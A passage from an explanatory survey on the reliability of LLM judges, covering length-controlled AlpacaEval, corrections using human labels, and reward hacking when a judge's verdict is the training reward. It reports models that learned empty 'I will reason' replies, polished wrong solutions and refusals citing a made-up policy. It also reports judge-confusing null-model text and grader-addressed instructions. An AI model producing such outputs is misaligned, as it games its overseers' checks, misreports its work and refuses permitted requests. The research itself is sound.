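Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The prompt tells the judge to consider how much each criterion matters for the question, so a judge that gives correctness more weight in mathematics and style more weight in fiction is following its instructions. A single regression over all questions would count part of this variation as unexplained. The researchers also recorded "no preference" when they couldn't extract a verdict from a reply, which weakens the link between verdicts and ratings. These two causes probably don't explain most of the 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but they may explain a good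 part of the 26% for GPT-4o mini.

The second measure, psychometric validity, tests whether the five criteria measure five different things. It averages three quantities from psychology: how consistent each criterion's ratings are across questions, how closely each criterion follows its own underlying factor rather than another's, and how distinct the criteria are from each other. The criteria were poorly separated, with a rank correlation above 0.93 between most pairs, so the judges were giving nearly the same rating five times. The correlation is partly explained by good answers tending to be good in several ways. But a more complete answer is often less concise, so a judge that distinguished completeness from conciseness should sometimes have rated them in opposite directions.

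Arena-Hard Auto turns the verdicts into a ranking with a method related to the Elo ratings in chess, counting strong preferences three times as much as weak ones. The criteria explain 99.8% of the variation in this final ranking. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. They are right that such a close fit isn't evidence of careful verdicts, but random departures from the rubric largely cancel over 500 questions. If a judge departs from the rubric because it favors one model's style, the errors add up, as they do for model A. Schematic adherence doesn't distinguish random departures from systematic ones, so a low value alone justifies investigating a ranking but not rejecting it.

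All four judges in this study are old, and three are small. A repeat of the study with judges from late 2026 might find much higher adherence.

### Length control and its limits

The best-known attempt to remove a surface cue from a benchmark dates from 2024. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and reports the model's win rate. The judge favored longer answers, so developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a logistic regression, which predicts each verdict from three terms:

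P(model wins) = logistic(model + length difference + instruction)

The regression has one term for how good the model is, one for how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and one for how hard the instruction is. After the regression was fitted, the win rate was recalculated with the length term set to zero to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

The correction was tested by telling models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The table gives the win rates in percent.

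| Evaluated model | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

The correction worked very well for Mixtral and well for GPT-4 Turbo. It reduced Claude 2.1's swing only from 15 points to 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo's swing grew slightly in absolute terms, but not relative to its win rate, which was also higher. Some of the remaining swing may be deserved, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

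Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the comparison covers 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places. The largest losses in rank were among open models trained on human preferences, which would make sense if their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers.

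Developers could still influence the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only a model's target length moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

Later that year, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the question, can match or beat the best verified models on benchmarks scored by an LLM judge. One null model, whose text was designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, where the best verified model had 57.5%. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard Auto, level with the best verified model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best had 8.96.

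The judge, a GPT-4 model from 2023, gave these scores because the text interfered with how it read the prompt, so they don't show that it rewarded form over substance. The researchers had first tried constant texts that merely sounded persuasive, including one that claimed to meet every criterion, and these won less than 1% of comparisons. Interference with the prompt is a security problem and needs a different remedy.

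The experiment also showed a side effect of length control, which corrects for one cue and assumes that the rest of the verdict is sound. The winning text had no content, but because it was short, the correction raised its AlpacaEval win rate by almost 10 points, from a raw 76.9%.

### Correcting a score with human labels

Length control requires the tester to know which cue misleads the judge. An alternative is to have people label a sample of the answers as right or wrong, measure the judge's error rates on that sample and work backwards to the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It solves the equation for measured accuracy for θ:

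θ = (m − f) / (s − f)

For the two models in the example, it gives

- A: (0.67 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%
- B: (0.635 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.585 / 0.90 = 65%

The correction restores the true order because it uses separate false-positive rates for the two models. Measuring them separately takes more labels, so a tester may reuse one set of rates for every model. Lee and colleagues show that the rates carry over to new data if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right, but the verdict of a judge that rewards form also depends on the answer's form.

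If the tester pools the labels for A and B, the common false-positive rate is about 16%. The corrected scores are then about 65% for A and 60% for B, almost the reverse of the truth. With shared rates, the formula divides the measured gap by s − f, which makes the gap larger but can't change its direction. This happened in Fiedler's biology test, where correction with shared rates increased Gemma 3's apparent deficit from 12.7 points to 33.

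Fiedler got better results with PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

θ = share right in the labelled sample + λ × (share the judge accepts in the full test − share it accepts in the labelled sample)

Suppose people label 500 of A's answers and find 63% right, a little above the true 60% by luck. The judge accepts 69% of this sample but 67% of the full test, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the full test. With λ = 0.7, the estimate is 63 + 0.7 × (67 − 69) = 61.6%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are barely related to whether answers are right, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

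The next table compares the methods on models A and B, assuming the judge grades 5,000 answers from each model and people label another 500 from each, drawn at random. The margins come from standard variance formulas, with all the samples treated as independent.

| Method | Expected lead of B (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −3.5 | ±1.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −4.4 | ±2.4 |
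| Human labels only | +5.0 | ±6.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | +5.0 | ±5.1 |
| PPI++ | +5.0 | ±3.8 |

The two methods with the narrowest margins give the wrong answer. Of the three that are right on average, only PPI++ would usually separate the models, and it needs 1,000 human labels. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduces the margin from 6.0 to 3.8 points, about the same reduction as using two and a half times as many human labels without the judge. That saving is worthwhile, but much smaller than one might expect given how cheap the judge's verdicts are.

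PPI++ can also fail when the judge is very poor. In biology, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated the lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8. Rogan–Gladen with separate rates gave an interval of −64 to +53 points for Mistral Large's verdicts, which is too wide to be useful. Fiedler advises testers to publish both error rates for each model and, when s − f is low or differs between models, to weaken their claims rather than look for a more favorable formula.

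Corrections based on human labels also work for scores other than right or wrong. In *MELISSA*, which graded 100 technical interviews conducted by AI, learning the judge's biases from expert annotations cut the judge's error by more than half. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts the judge separately for different groups of cases, but according to its ethics statement, the method may not protect groups missing from the labelled data. A new model with an unfamiliar style could be such a group.

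All these methods assume that the human labels are correct, but polished errors can fool people too. If the labellers accepted one in eight of A's wrong answers and none of B's, A would score 65%, the same as B, even after a perfect correction.

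## What happens when the judge's score is a training reward

Grading a model on a benchmark leaves the model unchanged, but in training the judge's verdicts alter it. Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle:

1. The answering model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The judge accepts or rejects each one.
3. The algorithm adjusts the model slightly, so that answers like the accepted ones become more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely.

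Suppose the model writes eight answers to the coat problem and the judge accepts two, the hasty note that answers £54 and the tidy solution that answers £52. Both earn the same reward, so the model becomes more likely to write each one again.

Using a judge's score as a training reward can make a small error grow. If 1% of a model's answers contain a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts, the pattern adds at most one point to a benchmark score. In training, each of those answers earns a reward, so the model produces the pattern more often and earns more rewards for it. After a few hundred steps, the pattern can appear in nearly all of the model's answers.

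### Replies that only announce reasoning

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge had a reference answer to every question and only needed to check whether the model's answer matched it. During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's replies were the same two-word phrase introducing reasoning, with no reasoning after it. Nearly all the other replies were similar. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

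Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten empty replies. Some were only a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the others announced a solution in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish without giving one. The table shows false-positive rates on five sets of questions, three of them in mathematics.

| Judge | Average | Highest for any reply and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
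| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (a specialized judge) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

An announcement of reasoning has the form of a solution without the substance. GPT-4o was plausibly rewarding that form, since it accepted the English announcements in 28% of cases and the blank space and punctuation marks in only 10%. Llama-3-70B can't have been, because it accepted the blank space and punctuation marks, which don't have the form of a solution, more often (86%) than the announcements (78%).

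Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare that solution, instead of the model's reply, with the reference. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall false-positive rate from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%.

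To fix this, the researchers retrained the judge. They had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as wrong. They added these examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and trained two judges, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, on the combined set.

| Judge | Empty replies accepted, average | Empty replies accepted, highest | Agreement with people (kappa) | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
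|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.1% |
| The same model, trained on the 160,000 answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 95.2% |

VerifyBench is a public test of judges that use reference answers. Most of the improvement over Qwen2.5-7B comes from ordinary training as a judge. The 20,000 extra examples mainly remove the remaining weak spots, with almost no loss of accuracy. The ten test replies were not among these examples but resemble them, so the results don't show how Master-RM would judge a complete solution that contains a mistake.

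### Predicting which flaw a model will find

A judge can have many flaws, and a model in training may exploit only one of them. Researchers had already studied how soon a model finds a particular flaw by planting known biases in the judge, as in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, left the judges as they were and tried to predict which of their existing flaws a model would exploit first. Their measure is exposure, the expected number of rewards that a pattern earns per training step:

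exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose the model writes 256 answers per step. In 2% of them, it writes only an opening bracket, which the judge accepts 69% of the time. In another 0.5%, it only announces that it will reason, which the judge accepts 86% of the time.

- Bracket: 256 × 0.02 × 0.69 ≈ 3.5 rewards per step
- Announcement: 256 × 0.005 × 0.86 ≈ 1.1 rewards per step

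The announcement fools the judge more easily, but the model gets three times as many rewards for the bracket, so it should learn the bracket first.

Two actual runs with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge gave similar figures. In both, the model being trained started exploiting the bracket at step 40. It started exploiting the announcement at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and by step 300 the announcement had replaced the bracket. This reversal makes sense because the algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group. Once most answers are brackets, an answer beats the average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts brackets. Exposure at the start therefore predicts which pattern a model exploits first, but not which one it ends up exploiting.

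#### The experiment

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems against seven judges, all of which could see the reference answer. They tracked 14 kinds of empty reply, including stray symbols, bare claims that the answer is correct and instructions addressed to the grader. Before training, they tested each judge with an example of each kind on 471 problems, and sampled the model 4,000 times per set of problems to measure how often it produced such replies.

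The unmodified model almost never produced these patterns. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers contained any of the 14, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught the model the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning. They made three versions, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples. This separates how often the model produces a pattern from how often the judge accepts it.

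A pattern counted as exploited if the share of test answers that contained it and were wrong but accepted by the judge rose by more than 5 points in two consecutive checks. The table compares three ways of predicting which pattern would be exploited first.

| Runs | Runs with exploitation | Named by highest exposure | Named by highest false-positive rate | Named by how often the model produces it |
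|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 of 36 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Only two patterns planted | 6 of 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One pattern blocked by a rule | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The main runs are the best guide to how much exposure adds to the simpler measures, because Lyu and colleagues chose the other runs so that exposure would disagree with at least one of those measures. That choice makes the other runs a good test of the formula but exaggerates how often the simpler measures fail. The false-positive rate alone predicts well whether a model will exploit a given pattern at all, which is an easier question. In the runs with four of the judges, its ROC-AUC was 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure.

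Exposure also predicted fairly well when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began after a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps it took. In the runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began somewhat earlier than predicted, but within the range Lyu and colleagues had recorded beforehand.

#### Why hard problems matter

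Four of the judges graded training on both easy problems, which the original model had solved in five to seven of eight attempts, and hard ones, which it had solved in one or two. The other three graded only hard problems. The model exploited judges only on hard problems. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, it exploited the judge on the hard set but not the easy one.

The algorithm explains much of this. It subtracts the average reward of the group from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

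A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The larger an answer's advantage, the more strongly the algorithm reinforces it. The vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.8. They accepted about 64% on easy problems, which gives 0.7. An accepted empty reply therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

A pattern must also score better than the model's ordinary answers. An empty reply that the judge accepts half the time scores higher than ordinary answers if the judge accepts only a fifth of them, but lower if it accepts two thirds. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the contrast.

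#### Why the more accurate judge did worse

One of the judges is a version of another with extra training for grading. This specialized judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on the model's ordinary answers, compared with 0.933 for the original. But on hard problems, the model exploited the specialized judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

The accuracy test could hardly have predicted this, because the unmodified model gave only one empty reply in about 9,000 answers, and a test of 1,000 answers would probably include none. The specialized judge was better than the original at grading ordinary answers, but it accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. It accepted an announcement of reasoning on 61%, compared with 37% for the original. Training made these rare replies common, so the outcome depended on how the judge graded them.

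#### How far the result reaches

The study used one small answering model and known flaws. In the three runs without planted patterns, the model didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which pattern becomes dominant once a model produces several, but not how often models start exploiting the judge without planted patterns. This can happen, as it did in the run that collapsed for Zhao and colleagues.

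None of the 14 patterns involves claiming that other people or models agree with the answer, so the study doesn't show whether training would teach a model to invent a consensus, though bare claims of correctness prevailed in some runs. The study also doesn't cover wrong answers that contain real mathematical work, because its detectors count those as honest attempts.

### Polished solutions with wrong results

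An operator can catch empty replies with a simple filter. Two studies from 2026 report a subtler result. In both, the model kept writing complete solutions, and a judge with no reference answer accepted more of them, even though no more of them were correct.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K against judges with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, over 150 training steps, measured on 200 problems held out of training.

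| Judge | Answers that are right, before and after | Answers the judge accepts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Shehata and Li predict that optimization against a judge abandons truth. This fits the weakest judges here, but accuracy held steady when Qwen2.5-7B was the judge. Even Qwen2.5-7B accepted some confident mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger answering model, with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the solution.

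To test whether the judge had caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the known answers. The larger model then improved by 5.4 points on 500 problems, with an interval of 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so its failure to improve under the judges may have had other causes, though its collapse under the weakest judges is harder to explain by those causes.

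In Wang's experiments, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and model. This seems to contradict the result for the two related judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, probably because Wang's models exploited ordinary-looking mistakes, which are common in accuracy tests, while empty replies are rare in them.

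#### When a model grades itself

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used the same model, Qwen3-4B, to write answers and to judge them, then used pairs of accepted and rejected answers as training examples. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after the first round were shorter than before and well structured, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded only correct answers, the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy didn't widen, and accuracy rose by 3 points.

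Other judges also accepted the new mistakes more often. Gemma-3-12B's false-positive rate rose from 76% to 92%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 48% to 57%. For a panel of three model families that accepted an answer only by unanimous vote, the rate rose from 44% to 65% on average over three runs. Using this panel as the reward didn't help, because the model learned to produce wrong answers that all three members accepted.

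The low accuracy was partly deliberate. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to leave it plenty of room for error, and the formula for measured accuracy, m, shows why this matters. With s and f again as the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, the judge overrates a model of true accuracy θ by

m − θ = f·(1 − θ) − (1 − s)·θ ≤ 1 − θ

If a model is right 20% of the time, a judge can overrate it by up to 80 points, and Zhou measured a gap of 74. With its normal reasoning, the same model was right 84% of the time on a related test, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was 9. The risk of overrating is therefore greatest on problems the model usually gets wrong.

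Zhou's judge solved 93% of these problems when it couldn't see the answer, yet it accepted 72% of wrong answers even when told to recompute the solution. When it had to write down its own result before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and the model earned a reward when the two results matched. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The model didn't become more accurate, but it didn't learn to fool the judge either. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and a result that can be compared exactly, which rules out essays and advice.

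Neither study shows that form persuaded the judges. The models in Wang's study had learned to write tidy solutions before training on the judge's rewards began, and the judges gave one-word verdicts without writing out any reasoning. Training may instead have selected mistakes that are hard to spot at a glance. Showing the judges the same mistakes in hasty notes would separate the two explanations.

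### Training on open-ended tasks

The clearest case of models learning the form a judge rewards, on requests without a single right answer, comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. The researchers then used the judges to train answering models.

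When the judges didn't reason, the answering models earned higher and higher rewards in training, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, but Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that a model based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse requests. It claimed that the request broke a usage policy it had made up, then added its own assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

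This answer states a rule, applies it and includes a check, as a careful decision would, but the rule doesn't exist. Such answers also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, which GPT-4.1 judges, the model beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in about 90% of comparisons and ranked above much stronger models. The two types of judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree before training, so testing them on fixed answers gave little warning of how differently they would behave as rewards.

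A detailed rubric doesn't remove the problem, because a model can learn to satisfy the rubric while getting worse at everything it leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical training run with a strong judge. Afterwards, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the trained model with the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. A model's rubric score can therefore rise while the same judges consider its answers worse overall. The comparison can't show which model would serve a patient better, because both preferences come from LLM judges.

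## Setting up a judge that depends less on form and social cues

The simplest way to limit an LLM judge's mistakes is to ask it for fewer verdicts. A program that compares two numbers isn't affected by layout or by a claim that most people favor one answer, so an operator should first find out how much of the judging a program can do.

### Use a check where one exists

For the coat problem, a program only has to compare the final figure with 54. This takes almost no compute and rejects empty replies, many of which LLM judges have accepted even when they had a reference answer. Code can be checked by running it on test cases, but these catch only the mistakes they cover.

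Software can also check mathematical proofs. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that a proof written for Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, needs no judge. A judge is still useful for deciding whether the formal theorem is the one its author meant, since a valid proof may prove a different theorem. This approach requires translating the proof into Lean's language.

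Some research problems have neither a reference answer nor a formal proof. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) gives a model a candidate solution as a worked example and measures whether the example helps it solve related problems with known answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, this method was right in 76.3% of cases, compared with 67.2% when the same model was used as an ordinary judge. The method only works if suitable related problems exist.

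### Grade the answer and the reasoning separately

A single score for a whole solution lets good presentation make up for a wrong result. Two separate verdicts prevent this. For one of them, the judge sees the question, the reference and the final answer, and decides only whether the answer matches. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats this check as a separate task from choosing the better of two responses. Leaving out the reasoning also removes the fluent traces that led weak judges to accept wrong answers.

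The judge grades the steps in a separate call. The operator records both verdicts without averaging them, because how much each one matters depends on the use. For example, the argument that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Such an argument may be acceptable in a benchmark of results but not in a maths tutor.

Chang's *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* describes a judge that grades reasoning without knowing the correct answer. It checks whether the answer follows from the model's own derivation, whether the derivation is consistent, and whether the user's hints dominated the derivation. The first check alone would pass the tidy but wrong solution to the coat problem, because £52 does follow from a combined discount of 35%.

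Separate grading doubles the number of calls, and the verdict on the reasoning is still the less reliable of the two. The judges in *C2-Faith* reported errors in about half of the sound solutions, so it is better to send solutions with bad reasoning grades to human review than to reject them.

### Remove what the judge doesn't need

The prompt should leave out the names of the answering models, other people's votes, earlier verdicts and any consequences of the verdict. *Context Over Content* tested three judges on 1,520 responses, changing only a sentence about consequences, and found that the judges became more lenient when told that low scores would lead to the model's retraining or decommissioning.

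Each member of a panel needs its own prompt, without a summary of what the others think. This deprives the judge of real information as well as invented information. An operator who has real votes can combine them with the verdict afterwards, weighting them by how accurate the voters have been.

Formatting is harder to remove because it is part of the answer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and one in plain prose. The style score, which is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. By comparison, the preference for a particular position was at most 0.04.

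On 30 of the pairs, every judge except GPT-4o chose markdown in 73% to 97% of cases, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Readers may find markdown easier to read, which would partly justify the judges' preference. The human sample is tiny, and all five judges date from 2024 or 2025.

Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, but didn't test this. It is easy to do and should reduce the influence of markdown specifically, though plain text can make tables and code harder to follow. It is harder to remove an answer's claim that colleagues have confirmed it, because a model that deletes such sentences might also change the argument.

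### Choose the judge and the prompt

Letting the judge reason before it gives a verdict is one of the better-supported improvements, at least for small models. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. The table gives the largest model's results (4 billion parameters), averaged over the benchmark's four categories.

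| Set-up | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| Several direct verdicts combined | 80.0% | 3.0× |
| Seven solved examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| Written rubric | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| Reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Reasoning helped most on difficult chats and on mathematics and coding. For safety, the rubric did better (95.3% versus 87.7%), probably because safety verdicts depend on a policy that the judge can't work out. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on difficult chats and safety even with reasoning, which is no better than guessing.

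Jayarao and colleagues also measured how many of the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts stayed the same under various cues.

| Change to the prompt | Same verdict, no reasoning | Same verdict, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority of 90% | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Irrelevant sentence about an assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Worse answer padded | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |

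The irrelevant sentence serves as a control for the claimed majority. The majority changed verdicts 2.6 points more often than the irrelevant sentence when the judge did not reason, and 2.0 points more often when it did. So reasoning made the judge steadier in general but hardly reduced the effect of the majority itself.

There is less evidence on larger and newer models. Grok-4.1 resisted pushback better with reasoning than without, but Gemma 4 yielded more to a senior colleague when reasoning was on. Reasoning is therefore a good default, but an operator would need to test whether it protects their judge against social cues.

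#### What better prompts achieve

Soumik compared nine strategies, including step-by-step reasoning, asking in both orders, and a prompt that combined both with a rubric. He tested them on MT-Bench, where people's preferences include ties, and on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. The table shows agreement with the human labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench, simple prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, simple prompt | LLMBar, step by step | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, combined |
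|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

The combined prompt improved agreement with people on MT-Bench by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash, but it didn't make the judges less sensitive to form. Claude's style score rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and Gemini Pro's barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.74. Step-by-step reasoning lowered these scores to 0.49 and 0.60, which is still a strong preference for markdown. A builder who compares prompts only on agreement with people could choose one that doesn't reduce this preference.

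Judging each pair in both orders lowered every judge's score on LLMBar because Soumik counted contradictory verdicts as ties, which are always wrong on LLMBar. Suppose the order decides the verdict on 22 of 100 pairs. A single call gets about 11 of these right by chance, so counting all 22 as ties lowers the score by about 11 points, roughly what GPT-4o lost. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) instead picks one of the two answers at random when the two verdicts disagree, which avoids the loss on average. These pairs are also good candidates for human review if the operator can afford it.

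#### Matching the set-up to the use

A judge can score answers reasonably well and still be bad at choosing between them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different scores, so 59.8% of pairs were tied. Asking the judge to compare the answers directly cut ties to 3.9% and raised the share of correct choices from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting each tie as half correct.

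*CatchBench* (2026) tested ten models on finding the step where an agent's run went wrong, and found that the format of the request made little difference to most of them. Reading the whole run in one call was best or tied for best with seven of the models, so the cheapest method was usually good enough. Since the best set-up varies, the builder should choose it on a separate set of cases and keep it fixed for the final test, as *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) does.

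### Ask for evidence, but keep the answers in view

A judge that states its preference first can write reasons to fit it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, propose a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference to prevent this. It has three turns:

1. The judge writes notes on each answer's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them. It may not give a verdict.
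2. The notes are now fixed. Using only these notes, the judge gives each answer 0 to 5 points per criterion.
3. The judge adds up the points, ranks the answers and justifies the ranking from the notes.

Tapwal and colleagues tested five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on pairs of summaries with the same content, written by the same model. The judges saw false labels attributing one summary to an LLM and the other to an older summarizing program, gave a verdict, and then saw the corrected labels. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with an ordinary prompt and 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference.

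Padding one of the summaries shifted the judge's ordinary verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points, but shifted verdicts under the protocol by at most 2 points. Merely telling the judge to consider the four criteria increased the shift to between 9 and 14 points. A more confident tone had similar effects.

These results show that the judges' verdicts were stable, but not that they were accurate. The two summaries were meant to be equally good, so a tie was the right verdict. Without labels, the judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases under the protocol and almost never under the ordinary prompt. But a judge that always declared a tie would also have resisted every cue. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and tested only summaries.

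The protocol can also reward form because it adds up points. Even if the judge's notes on the coat problem are perfect, the tidy answer might get 1 for accuracy, 4 for completeness, 4 for conciseness and 5 for fluency, a total of 14, while the hasty note gets 5, 3, 4 and 1, a total of 13. The wrong answer then wins, although the judge found the mistake. If correctness matters most, the builder should make it a condition for winning instead of one of four equal criteria.

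In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) tested a similar idea on stronger judges and found that it did harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both with reasoning, compared 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had a clear preference. In the locked versions, the final call received only the notes, not the answers.

| Set-up | Calls | Agreement, Claude | Agreement, GPT-5 | Tokens per verdict, Claude |
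|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 1 | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| Evidence and verdict together | 1 | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
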